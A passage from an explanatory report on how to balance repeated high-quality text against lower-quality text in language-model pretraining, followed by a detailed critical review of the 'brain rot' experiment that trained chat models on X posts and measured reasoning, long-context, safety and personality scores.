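In a short run, repeating good text is a better use of training than adding low-quality text. In a very long run, using only the good text wastes much more training than adding low-quality text does in a short one. Near the point where adding low-quality text becomes the better option, the choice hardly matters. At 20 trillion tokens, the best mixture is only 8% ahead of pure repetition.

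When to switch from repeating good text to adding worse text depends heavily on how much the worse text is assumed to be worth. If a fresh token of it is worth a fraction w of a good one, the switch comes after about R* × ln(1/w) repeats, which is about 3 repeats when w is 0.8 and about 25 when w is 0.2. The calculation also treats low-quality text as weak but harmless, so it leaves out active harm such as the interference that Allen-Zhu and Li measured with junk biographies. Text that does more harm than good has a negative worth, and under this formula a developer should never add it.

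### When repetition itself does harm

The effective-token formula levels off but never turns downwards, so it cannot describe a model that gets worse with repetition. Muennighoff and colleagues recognised this and left out runs with clear damage when they fitted it. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put the damage into the law as a separate cost:

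L = A / N^α + B / (U × (1 + R))^β + E + P × R × N / U

Repeated tokens count in full in the second term, but every repeat also adds to the last term. Each repeat adds more when the model is large and the dataset is small, because a large model memorises a small dataset more easily. The constant P measures how harmful repetition is for a given way of training.

Lovelace and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on FineWeb for up to 16 passes and fitted the law to the results. In runs with repetition, the law explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the effective-token formula. A version with four fitted constants explained 99%, and its penalty for repetition grew faster than the number of repeats.

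They then trained the model that each law predicted to be best for a fixed supply of text and computing power. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the Chinchilla law led to a 700-million-parameter model trained for 10 passes, which reached a perplexity of 20.4. Muennighoff and colleagues' law led to 950 million parameters and 7 passes, for a perplexity of 19.3. The new law led to 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes, for a perplexity of 17.7. A developer with spare computing power can therefore use it to train a larger model instead of repeating the text more or adding worse pages, though the larger model then takes more computing power to run.

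This work also makes the worked example's figure of 11 repeats look much less certain. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted the older formula to their own runs, R* came out at 7.8. It rose to 14.0 when they used ten times the usual weight decay, a training setting that pulls parameters towards zero and so limits memorisation. On the C4 runs that Muennighoff and colleagues published, it was 23.8. With these values, low-quality text worth half as much as good text becomes the better choice after about 5, 10 or 17 repeats. The stronger weight decay also cut P by about 70%, so part of the apparent harm from repetition depends on how the developer trains the model.

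### How much a worse token is worth

Under the quality term from Subramanyam and colleagues, D tokens of quality Q are worth D × Q^(γ/β) clean ones. On C4, the researchers damaged documents by swapping half the tokens for random ones. They found that γ and β were both near 0.40, so a dataset with half its documents damaged was worth about half as many clean tokens. The damaged documents thus contributed almost nothing. In the translation task, the researchers blanked out tokens instead, and damaged sentence pairs kept about a quarter of their value. Each estimate comes from a single small model and artificial damage.

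Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, worked with real pages instead. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese company ByteDance, took 3.7 trillion tokens of deduplicated English web text and scored every page with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers. They divided the pages into six bands, from the top 5% down to the bottom 20%, and trained models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters on three different mixtures of the bands, 27 runs in all. In their law, a model gains from each band an amount of information equal to

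f × M × log K × (1 − e^(−λr / log K))

M is the number of distinct tokens from the band, r is the number of passes over them, and K is the total number of training tokens. The rate λ rises with model size, so larger models use up a page's information in fewer passes. The density f is the value of a fresh token.

The fitted density falls by about 60% from each band to the next. A fresh token from the second band, just below the top 5%, is worth about 40% of a top token. One from the third band, between the top 20% and top 40%, is worth about 16%, and one from between the top 60% and top 80% is worth less than 3%. The illustrative value of one half is a little too high for pages that narrowly miss a strict filter and much too high for most of the pages the filter rejects. In the worked example, these values would make the second band worth adding after about 14 repeats and the third after about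 28.

These densities are rough because Liu and colleagues assumed that the worth falls by the same proportion at every step. They also left the bottom 20% of pages out of every mixture, so the law is not based on any evidence about the worst text.

### Why the best filter depends on the computing budget

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), a study of models trained on images with captions, Goyal and colleagues argued that the best filter for a short training run can be too strict for a long one. In their account, a small, clean dataset is better at first, but each example becomes less useful as the model sees it again, so a developer needs to know the computing budget before choosing a filter.

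Muennighoff and colleagues had run a smaller test of the same choice on text. They trained 4.2-billion-parameter models on 84 billion tokens, either in one pass over unfiltered C4 or in repeated passes over filtered versions. Keeping only the 25% of documents that most resembled Wikipedia raised average scores on 19 language tasks, even though the model went through them nearly twice. Strictly removing duplicates, which left so little text that the model went through it four times, did not help. Filtering helped more on a noisier dataset. They also found that Python code could replace up to half of the text without lowering the average score, so a developer can fill part of a gap with code instead of poor prose.

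Liu and colleagues used their law to predict the results of 100,000 random mixtures and selected the one with the best predicted result for each budget. The table shows their choices, converted into passes over the text, for a 7-billion-parameter model with 500 billion tokens of source text.

| Training tokens | Passes over the top 5% of pages | Passes over the next 15% | Share of training from all lower bands |
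|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion | 6.6 | 1.8 | 1% |
| 500 billion | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1% |
| 800 billion | 14.0 | 4.6 | 13% |
| 1,000 billion | 15.8 | 5.2 | 22% |

Training should include almost no pages outside the top 20% until the model has gone through the best pages at least ten times. Even with 1 trillion training tokens, a 1.2-billion-parameter model should use almost none of these lower-ranked pages and instead go through the top 5% about 20 times.

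The law's predictions were off by 0.15% on average and 0.96% at most on mixtures and model sizes outside the original fit, up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens. These errors are less impressive than they look, since doubling the information a model gains lowers the loss by only 3% under the fitted law. In a more demanding test on 25 new mixtures for a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the correlation between predicted and measured loss was 0.76, which is high enough to identify promising mixtures but not to rank those with similar losses. In a trial with a 2.5-billion-parameter model, the mixture chosen using the law beat the preset mixtures.

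At Apple, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied a small supply of valuable text mixed with unlimited general text, in more than 2,000 runs with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. Their law counts every general token in full and discounts repeats of the valuable text:

effective tokens = (1 − h) × D + τ × T

Here h is the share of training that goes to the valuable text, D is the total number of training tokens, T is the effective number of valuable tokens after discounting repeats, and τ is how much a valuable token is worth relative to a general one. The loss also includes a small penalty that rises with h.

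In one set of runs, Sedova and colleagues used the highest-scoring DCLM web pages as the valuable text and varied the cut-off. The top 1% came to 26 million tokens. With a short training budget, pages ranked between the top 1% and top 5% gave the lowest loss. After about 5 billion training tokens, the top 10% gave a lower loss. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1% alone.

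This result supports Goyal and colleagues, but it exaggerates the case against strict filters. The researchers gave the valuable text a share of at least 10%, and even 10% meant more than 100 passes over the top 1% by the end. Few developers would repeat a dataset that often. The models also had only about 100 million parameters.

The law from Sedova and colleagues was less accurate for quality than for other kinds of scarce text. They fitted it to the first half of each training run and tested it on the second. It explained 95% of the variation in loss for scarce German text, 88% for mathematics and 71% for high-quality pages. A formula based on the work of Goyal and colleagues did worse on the quality runs than guessing the average. Sedova and colleagues also calculated how much training a developer would waste by following each formula instead of using the best mixture in hindsight. The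 median waste was 26% of training tokens for their law, 31% for the formula based on Goyal and colleagues, and 88% for one that ignored repetition.

### How many passes suit a larger model

Developers usually tune a mixture on small models and then apply it to a large one. Two studies from the second half of 2026 tested whether the best number of passes carries over. One found that it rises with model size, and the other found that it falls.

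In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) kept training tokens per parameter constant, so larger models trained on more text. They repeated text from one field one to seven times and filled the rest of the budget with fresh web pages. Each extra pass therefore replaced some fresh web text, much as it would for a developer choosing between them. Loss on unseen text from the same field was lowest after 5 or 6 passes for mathematics, 4 or 5 for code, and 3 or 4 for Wikipedia and medical text. The best number of passes rose slightly with model size.

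The common rule that four passes over the same text do almost no harm also holds better in some fields than in others. When Li and colleagues held the total share of mathematics constant, four passes over a small set were almost as good as one pass over a set four times as large. With Wikipedia, the loss rose sharply after two passes. In general, text that was easier to predict could be repeated more times before results got worse.

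In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) kept the scarce text at 100 million tokens and 80% of the training data for every model size. The best number of passes over the scarce text fell as models grew. On Wikipedia text, it was 48 for a model with 35 million parameters and 24 for one with 80 million. On Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematical text, a 50-million-parameter model did better with 16 passes than with 8. A 520-million-parameter model did much better with 8, which lowered its loss by about 0.5 in two separate experiments and halved the training compute.

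The best setting for a small model can work badly for a larger one. On medical papers and court rulings, using the 80-million-parameter model's best number of passes for the 520-million-parameter model raised the loss by 0.85 and 2.49, respectively. Wang and Kanamori suggest using small models only to choose a shortlist of three settings, then testing those at the larger size. At both 200 million and 520 million parameters, the shortlist contained the best of the seven settings they had originally planned to test.

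The two studies conflict less than they seem to. At a given number of passes, Wang and Kanamori's larger model saw no more text than a smaller one, so it memorised the scarce text sooner. Li and colleagues gave a larger model more good text and more general pages. Sedova and colleagues and Liu and colleagues found, in their own experiments or fitted laws, that the best number of passes falls as the model grows and rises as the training run lengthens, so increasing both has opposing effects. A developer who has run out of good text can lengthen training with general pages, as Li and colleagues did, but has a fixed stock of good text, as Wang and Kanamori did, so neither experiment matches that situation exactly.

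The studies differ on when fresh text becomes the better choice. Li and colleagues put it after 3 to 6 passes, while Sedova and colleagues found that 15 to 20 passes over scarce text could be best. Part of the gap probably comes from how much a model can learn from the fresh text. A model learns little German from English pages, so repeats stayed useful for longer in the German experiments. Rejected English pages have much more in common with good English pages, which favours an earlier switch. Their lower quality favours a later one, and the densities from Liu and colleagues suggest that quality falls quickly. All of these studies support a few passes over good text before adding much worse text, and none supports repeating a small, excellent set indefinitely. They do not agree on a number between those extremes, and none used a separate supply of social media posts as the added text.

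The formulas also rate a mixture almost entirely by the trained model's loss on unseen text or its average score on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Two batches of fresh text that lower the loss equally therefore get the same value, even if one makes the model more hostile or more likely to repeat false claims.

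## Continued training on X posts: the "brain rot" experiment

In the best-known experiment on real social media posts, reported in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained finished chat models further on posts from X, then tested their reasoning, reading of long texts, safety and answers to a personality questionnaire. "Brain rot" is slang for the mental decline supposedly caused by trivial online content, and Oxford University Press named it word of the year for 2024. The researchers proposed that junk text causes a similar lasting decline in language models. They posted the paper in October 2025 and added the subtitle "A Pilot Study on Twitter/X" when they revised it in 2026.

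### Two definitions of junk

The researchers started with a million public posts and removed any that contained characters outside basic ASCII, which excludes emoji and most text in other languages. They then defined junk in two ways, one based on engagement and one on content.

Under the engagement definition, a junk post has fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 total interactions (likes, reposts, replies and quotes). A control post has more than 100 tokens and no interactions. The idea is that X's recommendation system promotes posts that get reactions, and that short posts get them more easily. The definition doesn't depend on what a post is about, so a good one-line joke counts as junk if it gets enough interactions.

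This comparison leaves out most posts, including long ones that became popular and short ones that nobody noticed. The control posts are also unusual. A full-length English post has only about 70 tokens, so one with more than 100 is probably either over the standard character limit or full of links, usernames and numbers, which split into many tokens. The researchers found only 1.22 million tokens of such posts, or at most about 12,000 posts out of the million.

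For the content definition, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labeled each post as junk or high-quality. Under its instructions, junk includes conspiracy theories, clickbait, misinformation, spam, very brief posts without substance, and posts that show off holidays or perfect relationships, while high-quality posts are accurate, thoughtful or educational.

Three graduate students labelled a random sample by hand, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with them 76% of the time. The conference submission of *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* reports this as 107 matching labels out of 141. Random labels in the same proportions would match about 53% of the time, so the agreement is moderate. The students thought around 30% of the posts that GPT-4o-mini called junk were high-quality. Mislabelled posts make the junk and control sets more alike, which would tend to hide part of any effect.

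The two definitions also overlap. Longer posts were more likely to get the high-quality label (correlation 0.46), while popularity was almost unrelated to the label (0.07).

### The models, the dose and the tests

The four models were Meta's Llama 3 8B and three from the Chinese company Alibaba: Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5 0.5B. The number before each B is the model's size in billions of parameters. All four had already been through post-training and could answer questions.

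Each model trained for three epochs on about 1.22 million tokens of posts, or around 3.7 million tokens in total. Those 1.22 million tokens would make up less than a ten-millionth of a 15-trillion-token pre-training set. To test smaller doses of junk, the researchers replaced part of it with control posts and kept the total about the same.

Next-token training on posts damages a chat model's ability to follow instructions, which would lower its scores on almost any test. Xing and colleagues therefore gave every model another round of instruction tuning afterwards, on 5,000 examples from the public Alpaca dataset. This included the base model in their comparisons, which saw no posts, and the control model, which had trained on the control posts.

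The researchers tested reasoning with the school science questions in ARC, with and without a request to think step by step. For long texts, they used RULER, a set of 13 tasks in which a model must find or combine details scattered through artificial text. The texts were 4,096 tokens long, or about 3,000 English words. The paper's overview table mistakenly describes ARC as visual puzzles on grids, which are from ARC-AGI, an unrelated test with a similar name.

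AdvBench measures safety by giving a model harmful instructions. HH-RLHF contains prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o rated the responses to both, and the researchers converted the ratings to a risk score of up to 100, where higher is worse. The personality test, TRAIT, consists of multiple-choice questions about eight traits.

### Llama 3 after short, popular posts

Llama 3 8B showed the clearest damage. The table gives its results under the engagement definition.

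| Test | Base | Control posts | Junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 77.7 | 75.6 | 70.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 47.5 | 46.2 | 41.6 |
| ARC-Challenge, step by step | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| RULER, all tasks | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| RULER, finding the most common words | 91.8 | 83.7 | 52.3 |
| HH-RLHF risk (lower is better) | 57.2 | 63.4 | 70.8 |
| AdvBench risk (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |

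On ARC-Challenge with step-by-step reasoning, Llama scored 20 points lower after training on junk posts than it did before. Training on the control posts also lowered its score by about 5 points, so that part of the loss reflects the further training or something all the posts had in common. The remaining 14.9 points amount to about 175 more wrong answers for the junk-trained model than for the control model on the 1,172 test questions, a difference far too large to be explained by the choice of questions.

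Without step-by-step reasoning, the junk and control models differed by only 4.6 points. The junk model seems to have lost much of the benefit of working through a problem, and the researchers investigated this loss separately.

Junk training affected some RULER tasks much more than others, which the average doesn't show. Llama still found a single hidden sentence at least 97% of the time after junk training. But its score fell from 98.3 to 22.4 on tracking the values of variables through a text, and from 100 to 35.6 on the hardest search among similar distractors.

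The base model's AdvBench score was already high at 61.4. The Alpaca tuning is a likely cause, because earlier research had found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Junk posts raised the risk much more than control posts did, so Llama's safety result isn't only a side effect of extra training.

### Smaller doses and sensational posts

Llama's scores fell as the share of junk rose, though not smoothly. The table shows its ARC-Challenge scores without step-by-step reasoning and its average RULER scores for both definitions of junk.

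| Share of junk | ARC, engagement | RULER, engagement | ARC, content | RULER, content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.2 | 89.7 | 47.4 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 46.2 | 89.7 | 47.4 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 43.4 | 80.0 | 47.7 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 44.5 | 79.0 | 47.9 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 41.6 | 71.0 | 42.6 | 86.2 |

Under the engagement definition, the scores at 0% and 20% junk are identical, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. The paper's first version had small declines at 20%, from 47.8 to 46.5 on ARC and from 90.5 to 88.5 on RULER. Either way, most of the decline came at higher percentages. The RULER score fell about 10 points between 20% and 50% junk and another 8 between 80% and 100%.

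Junk under the content definition did less harm. On step-by-step ARC, Llama scored 77.2 before training, 76.6 after high-quality posts and 67.7 after junk. Training on a mixture of 80% junk and 20% high-quality posts did no measurable harm on ARC and lowered its RULER score by about a point, so almost all of the decline appeared only when the model was trained on junk alone.

Llama's AdvBench risk score rose from 61.4 in the base model to 83.8 after training on posts that GPT-4o-mini had rated high-quality, and to 84.4 after training on junk posts. If the junk model had been compared only with the base model, the increase would have seemed to come from sensational content, but accurate, thoughtful posts caused nearly the same increase.

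As with other continual pre-training experiments, these results don't show what a small share of posts would do in pre-training. Even the 20% result doesn't, because the other 80% of the data was also posts from X. Xing and colleagues now state that their doses are not estimates of how much junk is on the internet or in any company's training set.

### The other models declined less

On step-by-step ARC, Qwen2.5 7B scored 88.1 before training, 88.0 after control posts and 83.5 after engagement junk. Qwen3 4B scored 89.9, 90.3 and 86.4. The gaps between control and junk are 4.5 and 3.9 points, or roughly 50 of the 1,172 questions for each model, compared with 14.9 points for Llama. The loss is noticeable, but both models still scored much higher than Llama had before it saw any posts.

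The next table compares the three Qwen models before any posts and after engagement junk.

| Model | RULER, base | RULER, junk | AdvBench risk, base | AdvBench risk, junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.3 | 88.6 | 37.8 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 95.0 | 93.3 | 23.2 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 76.8 | 47.6 | 67.0 | 88.0 |

Qwen3 4B hardly lost any ability to work with long texts. The smallest model lost more than Llama did, and its score on step-by-step ARC fell from 43.3 to 31.4, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

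The safety scores of the two larger Qwen models are weaker evidence that junk posts harm safety than they appear. In the paper's earlier tables, training on control posts also raised AdvBench risk, to 45.6 for Qwen2.5 7B and 40.8 for Qwen3 4B. The Qwen2.5 7B score is slightly worse than the model's score after junk. Under the content definition, Qwen3 4B was safer after junk (26.2) than after high-quality posts (33.8).

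Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 declined far less than the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Qwen3 is a newer model with different training data and post-training, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. Xing and colleagues later trained a much larger model, Llama 3 70B, on engagement junk, and its score fell from 57.8 to 52.7 on ARC-Challenge and from 82.4 to 80.1 on ARC-Easy. They reported no control run for it, so some of this drop may come from further training of any kind. The 8B model lost 5.9 points on ARC-Challenge between base and junk, so the model almost nine times larger lost nearly as much.

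None of these models is close to the current frontier, and nobody has published the same test on a leading model.

### What an average over four models means

The paper's headline statistic combines the four models. It reports "non-trivial declines", meaning a Hedges' g above 0.3, in reasoning, long-context understanding and safety. Hedges' g expresses the difference between two group averages in units of the spread within the groups, with a correction for small samples:

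g = (1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9)) × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the control and junk groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of models in them. The pooled standard deviation, s, measures how much scores vary from one model to another. With four models in each group, the correction is 0.87.

Under the content definition, the four models averaged 74.2 on step-by-step ARC after training on high-quality posts and 71.1 after junk, with a pooled standard deviation of 22.5. So g = 0.87 × 3.1 / 22.5, or about 0.12. The same calculation gives 0.25 for RULER, so both values are below 0.3. For engagement junk, the earlier figures give 0.26 on step-by-step ARC and 0.55 on RULER.

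The standard deviation is large because the models' scores on this test differ widely for reasons unrelated to the posts, from about 41 for a model with half a billion parameters to about 90 for the best ones. Dividing instead by the spread of the four models' individual declines, which were 8.9, 2.6, 0.3 and 0.7 points, gives a g of almost 0.6 after the correction for four pairs. The first version of the paper reported effects above 0.3 on reasoning and long texts under both definitions of junk. For content junk, whether that is true depends on which spread is used. The declines are more informative than either value of g, and they come mostly from Llama.

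Four models are also too few to give a reliable margin of error. The researchers calculated 90% confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples at random from the existing results, with repeats allowed. Four models can form only 35 different samples this way, and three of the models come from the same company. If junk made no difference and each model were equally likely to improve or decline, all four would still decline one time in 16.

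The experiment shows that a small dose of short, popular posts can seriously damage at least one widely used model, and that the decline isn't unique to that model. It can't show how large the effect is in language models generally. The published tables have only one score for each model and mixture, so small differences between neighbouring doses could come from chance variation between training runs.

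### The "dark traits"

The personality results received some of the most alarming coverage. Fortune (2025) reported that brain rot brought out a model's "darkest" traits and that models including Llama 3 and versions of Qwen became less agreeable after junk training. The personality changes appeared mostly in Llama. The table shows TRAIT scores before training on any posts and after training on engagement junk.

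| Model | Psychopathy | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 → 75.7 | 17.8 → 33.0 | 33.5 → 47.0 | 75.6 → 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 → 1.1 | 20.4 → 21.8 | 9.8 → 13.3 | 84.8 → 82.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.5 → 2.1 | 48.0 → 26.1 | 27.4 → 19.9 | 55.9 → 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.5 → 12.2 | 26.7 → 25.2 | 20.0 → 30.0 | 71.6 → 72.8 |

Llama's psychopathy score rose enormously after training on junk posts. Training on the control posts, which were long and which nobody had liked or shared, produced about half that increase, bringing the score to 39.7. Qwen2.5 7B stayed near 1. Qwen3 4B scored much lower on all three dark traits after training on junk, and much higher on agreeableness. The average psychopathy score across the four models rose from 8.4 to 22.8, but without Llama it fell from 10.5 to 5.1.

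Narcissism rose more evenly, by 3.5 to 13.5 points in three of the four models. Psychopathy rose in the same three, but by less than 3 points in each except Llama. Llama also became more extraverted and more open, which the researchers count as positive changes.

Even within Llama, the scores moved erratically. Under the content definition, Llama's psychopathy score was 25.8 after training on high-quality posts alone, 9.3 with 80% junk, and 46.1 with pure junk. If junk steadily raised the score, the 80% mixture should have scored near the top of this range. A more plausible reading is that Llama's answers to these questions are unstable after any further training on posts.

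TRAIT measures which options a model selects in a questionnaire. A model with a high score might also be hostile towards users, but the experiment didn't include conversations to test this. The AdvBench results are better evidence of a practical risk because the model had to respond to harmful requests.

### What changed after the first version

The paper's first version defined control posts as long posts with up to 500 interactions, while the current version requires them to have no interactions. The junk results stayed the same, but the control results changed, which also changed the measured effect of junk.

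| Result under the engagement definition | Control, first version | Control, current version | Difference from junk, first version | Difference from junk, current version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, step-by-step ARC | 74.9 | 72.1 | 17.7 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, RULER | 90.5 | 89.7 | 19.5 | 18.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, AdvBench risk | 77.6 | 68.0 | 11.2 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, psychopathy | 33.5 | 39.7 | 42.2 | 36.0 |
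| Qwen2.5 7B, step-by-step ARC | 88.4 | 88.0 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, step-by-step ARC | 87.7 | 90.3 | 1.3 | 3.9 |

Llama's reasoning effect shrank a little and its safety effect nearly doubled. For Qwen3 4B, the reasoning effect tripled, although the junk-trained model's score did not change. Small effects in this experiment therefore depend a good deal on the choice of comparison posts. Llama's large losses in reasoning and long-text ability appear in both versions.

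The first version also dated the posts to 2010, which the researchers later corrected. That date was hard to reconcile with the design, since Twitter then limited posts to 140 characters, or about 35 tokens, and the control posts have more than 100 tokens. The project's website, also titled *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, gives the first version's figures, so readers may still come across them.

Xing and colleagues also made their claims more cautious. In the first abstract, they concluded that "data quality is a causal driver of LLM capability decay". In the current one, they conclude that social effects of data "could be" such a driver in continual pre-training. Their conclusion section used to describe the hypothesis as empirically validated and now calls the evidence initial. They added comparisons with ordinary web text and randomly chosen posts, and a warning that the results don't show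 that every social media platform has the same effect. Reddit, for instance, has longer discussions organised by topic. But the abstract still describes a "lasting cognitive decline" and lists psychopathy and narcissism among the traits that junk inflates, without mentioning that Qwen3 4B scored lower on both after training on junk than before.

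## What explains the decline after training on X posts, and can it be undone

Llama 3 8B showed the clearest damage from short, popular posts, so Xing and colleagues used it for nearly all their follow-up experiments. Some replaced the junk posts with other text and kept the amount of training the same. Others changed the training settings or tried to repair the damaged model.

### Ordinary web text and random posts

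Part of the decline comes from further training of any kind. To measure it, the researchers trained Llama on the same number of tokens from the web dataset C4, then gave it the same instruction tuning. They did the same with randomly chosen posts from their X collection.

| Test | Base | C4 | Random posts | Junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 77.7 | 76.0 | 71.9 | 70.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 47.5 | 45.2 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
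| ARC-Challenge, step by step | 77.2 | 66.6 | 66.8 | 57.2 |
| RULER | 93.9 | 90.3 | 76.4 | 71.0 |
| HH-RLHF risk (lower is better) | 57.2 | 62.8 | 67.8 | 70.8 |
| AdvBench risk (lower is better) | 61.4 | 75.2 | 83.1 | 88.8 |

Training on C4 lowered the step-by-step score by 10.6 points, compared with 20 points for junk posts, so about half of the loss after junk posts can be explained without social media. A likely cause is that plain next-token training weakens habits Llama learned in post-training, such as writing out its reasoning when asked, and the 5,000 Alpaca examples only partly restore them. Junk posts lowered the score by 14.9 points more than the control posts did, but only 9.4 points more than C4 did.

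Training on C4 lowered Llama's score on RULER, a long-text benchmark, by only 3.6 points, while training on junk posts lowered it by 22.9, so further training by itself explains little of the loss from junk posts. On AdvBench, C4 raised risk about half as much as junk posts did.

Training on random posts lowered Llama's step-by-step reasoning score about as much as training on C4 did (the two scores differ by about two questions out of 1,172). When Llama answered directly, random posts lowered its scores more than C4 did, by about 3 additional points on ARC-Challenge and 4 on ARC-Easy. Random posts also caused about three-quarters as much loss on RULER as junk posts did, and nearly four-fifths as much increase in risk on AdvBench.

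This is a problem for a developer who scrapes posts without selecting them. Xing and colleagues suggest screening posts by engagement as a safeguard, but only 2.84% of the posts in their collection had more than 500 interactions. Removing those posts would leave a random sample almost unchanged, and presumably almost as harmful. Keeping only posts of more than 100 tokens would change the sample much more, but would discard 96% of the text. The case against raw posts is strongest if the model has to work with long documents.

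However, the random-post result doesn't fit the rest of the paper. In the content-based experiment, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts into junk and high-quality, so a random sample should be a mixture of the two. Llama scored 86.2 on RULER after training only on the junk and 93.8 after training on the high-quality posts. A mixture should give a score between those, but random posts gave 76.4. Either the researchers prepared the random sample differently, or scores can vary by around 10 points between training runs. If scores vary that much, many of the smaller differences in the paper are weak evidence of a real effect.

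### Short posts and popular posts

The engagement definition counts posts as junk if they are both short and popular. To separate the effects of length and popularity, the researchers compared short posts with long ones, regardless of popularity, and then popular posts with posts with no interactions, regardless of length.

| Test | Short posts | Long posts | Difference | Popular posts | No interactions | Difference |
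|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, step by step | 65.2 | 75.2 | 10.0 | 54.1 | 70.7 | 16.6 |
| RULER | 73.2 | 90.1 | 16.9 | 70.2 | 83.9 | 13.7 |
| AdvBench risk (lower is better) | 89.8 | 61.2 | 28.6 | 71.2 | 64.8 | 6.4 |

Popularity made a larger difference than length on only one of these three tests. Length made a somewhat larger difference on RULER and more than four times the difference on AdvBench. The abstract nevertheless calls popularity a better indicator of the brain rot effect than length. The body of the paper more accurately describes popularity as more important for reasoning and length as more important for long texts.

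Even so, I would not dismiss the popularity result, which is the strangest one in the paper.

Llama's training text did not include like counts, so popular posts must differ from others in their wording or subject. They make up 2.84% of the posts and 2.86% of the tokens, so they are about as long as other posts on average. Nobody has identified the difference.

The shortness of some posts is a simpler explanation for the drop in RULER scores, but it can't be the whole explanation. A post of fewer than 30 tokens has no distant text that could help predict the next token, so it gives the model no practice in using such text. However, popular posts of ordinary length lowered the RULER score even more than short posts did.

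The AdvBench results are hard to interpret. Training on random posts raised the risk score to 83.1, compared with 71.2 for popular posts and 64.8 for posts with no interactions. Chance variation between runs is a more plausible explanation for this than posts with between 1 and 500 interactions being the most harmful.

### Vocabulary, duplication and tone

Junk posts might also do harm because they use a small vocabulary or repeat each other. Xing and colleagues checked the first possibility with the type-token ratio, the number of distinct tokens divided by the total. The ratio was 0.0353 for engagement junk and 0.0326 for the control posts, or roughly 43,000 and 40,000 distinct tokens in sets of 1.22 million tokens, so the junk had a slightly richer vocabulary. The researchers conclude that incoherence, unreliable facts or poor reasoning are more likely causes, but a count of distinct tokens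 gives no evidence for any of these.

Duplication doesn't explain the decline under the engagement definition either, because the control posts had more duplicates than the junk. Exact duplicates made up 14.1% of the control posts and 5.1% of the junk, or 20.6% and 5.7% with near-duplicates included. The control posts were long and nobody reacted to them, so this many copies suggest automated notices or adverts, which would make them an odd standard of comparison. Under the content definition, junk had more exact duplicates than the high-quality posts (2.6% against 0.5%), but too few to explain much.

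The two sets do differ in tone. The researchers ran automatic classifiers on 5,000 posts from each. Average negative sentiment was 0.175 in the engagement junk and 0.058 in the control posts. Anger and toxicity were also higher in the junk, though still low, and words such as "I" and "my" were about four times as common.

These differences in tone could have contributed to Llama's personality scores, but results from the content-based sets were mixed. The junk posts in those sets were also angrier and more toxic than the control posts. After training on them, Llama scored higher on psychopathy but slightly lower on narcissism and Machiavellianism. Xing and colleagues present tone only as a possible contributor. Testing its effect properly would require posts that differ in tone and little else.

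### Learning rate, repetition and model size

The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's parameters, mattered as much as the choice of posts.

| Learning rate | ARC-Challenge, control | ARC-Challenge, junk | RULER, control | RULER, junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of standard | 50.4 | 46.3 | 91.9 | 87.6 |
| Standard | 46.2 | 41.6 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Ten times standard | 37.0 | 25.2 | 40.3 | 11.6 |

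Training at one tenth of the standard learning rate avoided most of the damage. The junk-trained model came within about a point of the base model on ARC-Challenge and about six points on RULER. At ten times the standard rate, even the control posts badly damaged Llama's ability to work with long texts. The tenfold increase lowered the control model's RULER score by 49 points, while replacing control posts with junk at the standard rate lowered the score by 19.

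At a lower learning rate, the model also learns less from the posts. The training loss started at 4.57 and fell to 3.03 at the lowest rate, compared with 2.20 at the highest. Lowering the rate narrowed the gap between the control and junk models from 18.7 points to 4.3 on RULER, but only from 4.6 to 4.1 on ARC-Challenge, because the control model improved as well. The experiment doesn't show whether a model trained at a low rate for long enough to learn as much from the posts would end up with the same damage.

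Repeating the posts explains little of the decline. Llama's RULER score dropped from 93.9 to 72.3 after a single pass over 1.22 million tokens of junk, and two more passes lowered it only to 71.0. ARC-Easy fell more gradually, from 73.2 after one pass to 70.2 after three.

Llama 3 70B, a larger model, also lost about 5 points on ARC-Challenge after training on junk posts, but there was no control run. The 8B model's score on this test fell 1.3 points after training on control posts and 2.3 after training on C4. If further training affected the larger model similarly, the junk would account for about 3 or 4 of its 5 lost points. For the larger model, the researchers reported only the two ARC tests, both without step-by-step reasoning, so the effect on its long-text ability and safety, which declined sharply in the smaller model, is unknown.

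### Answers without reasoning

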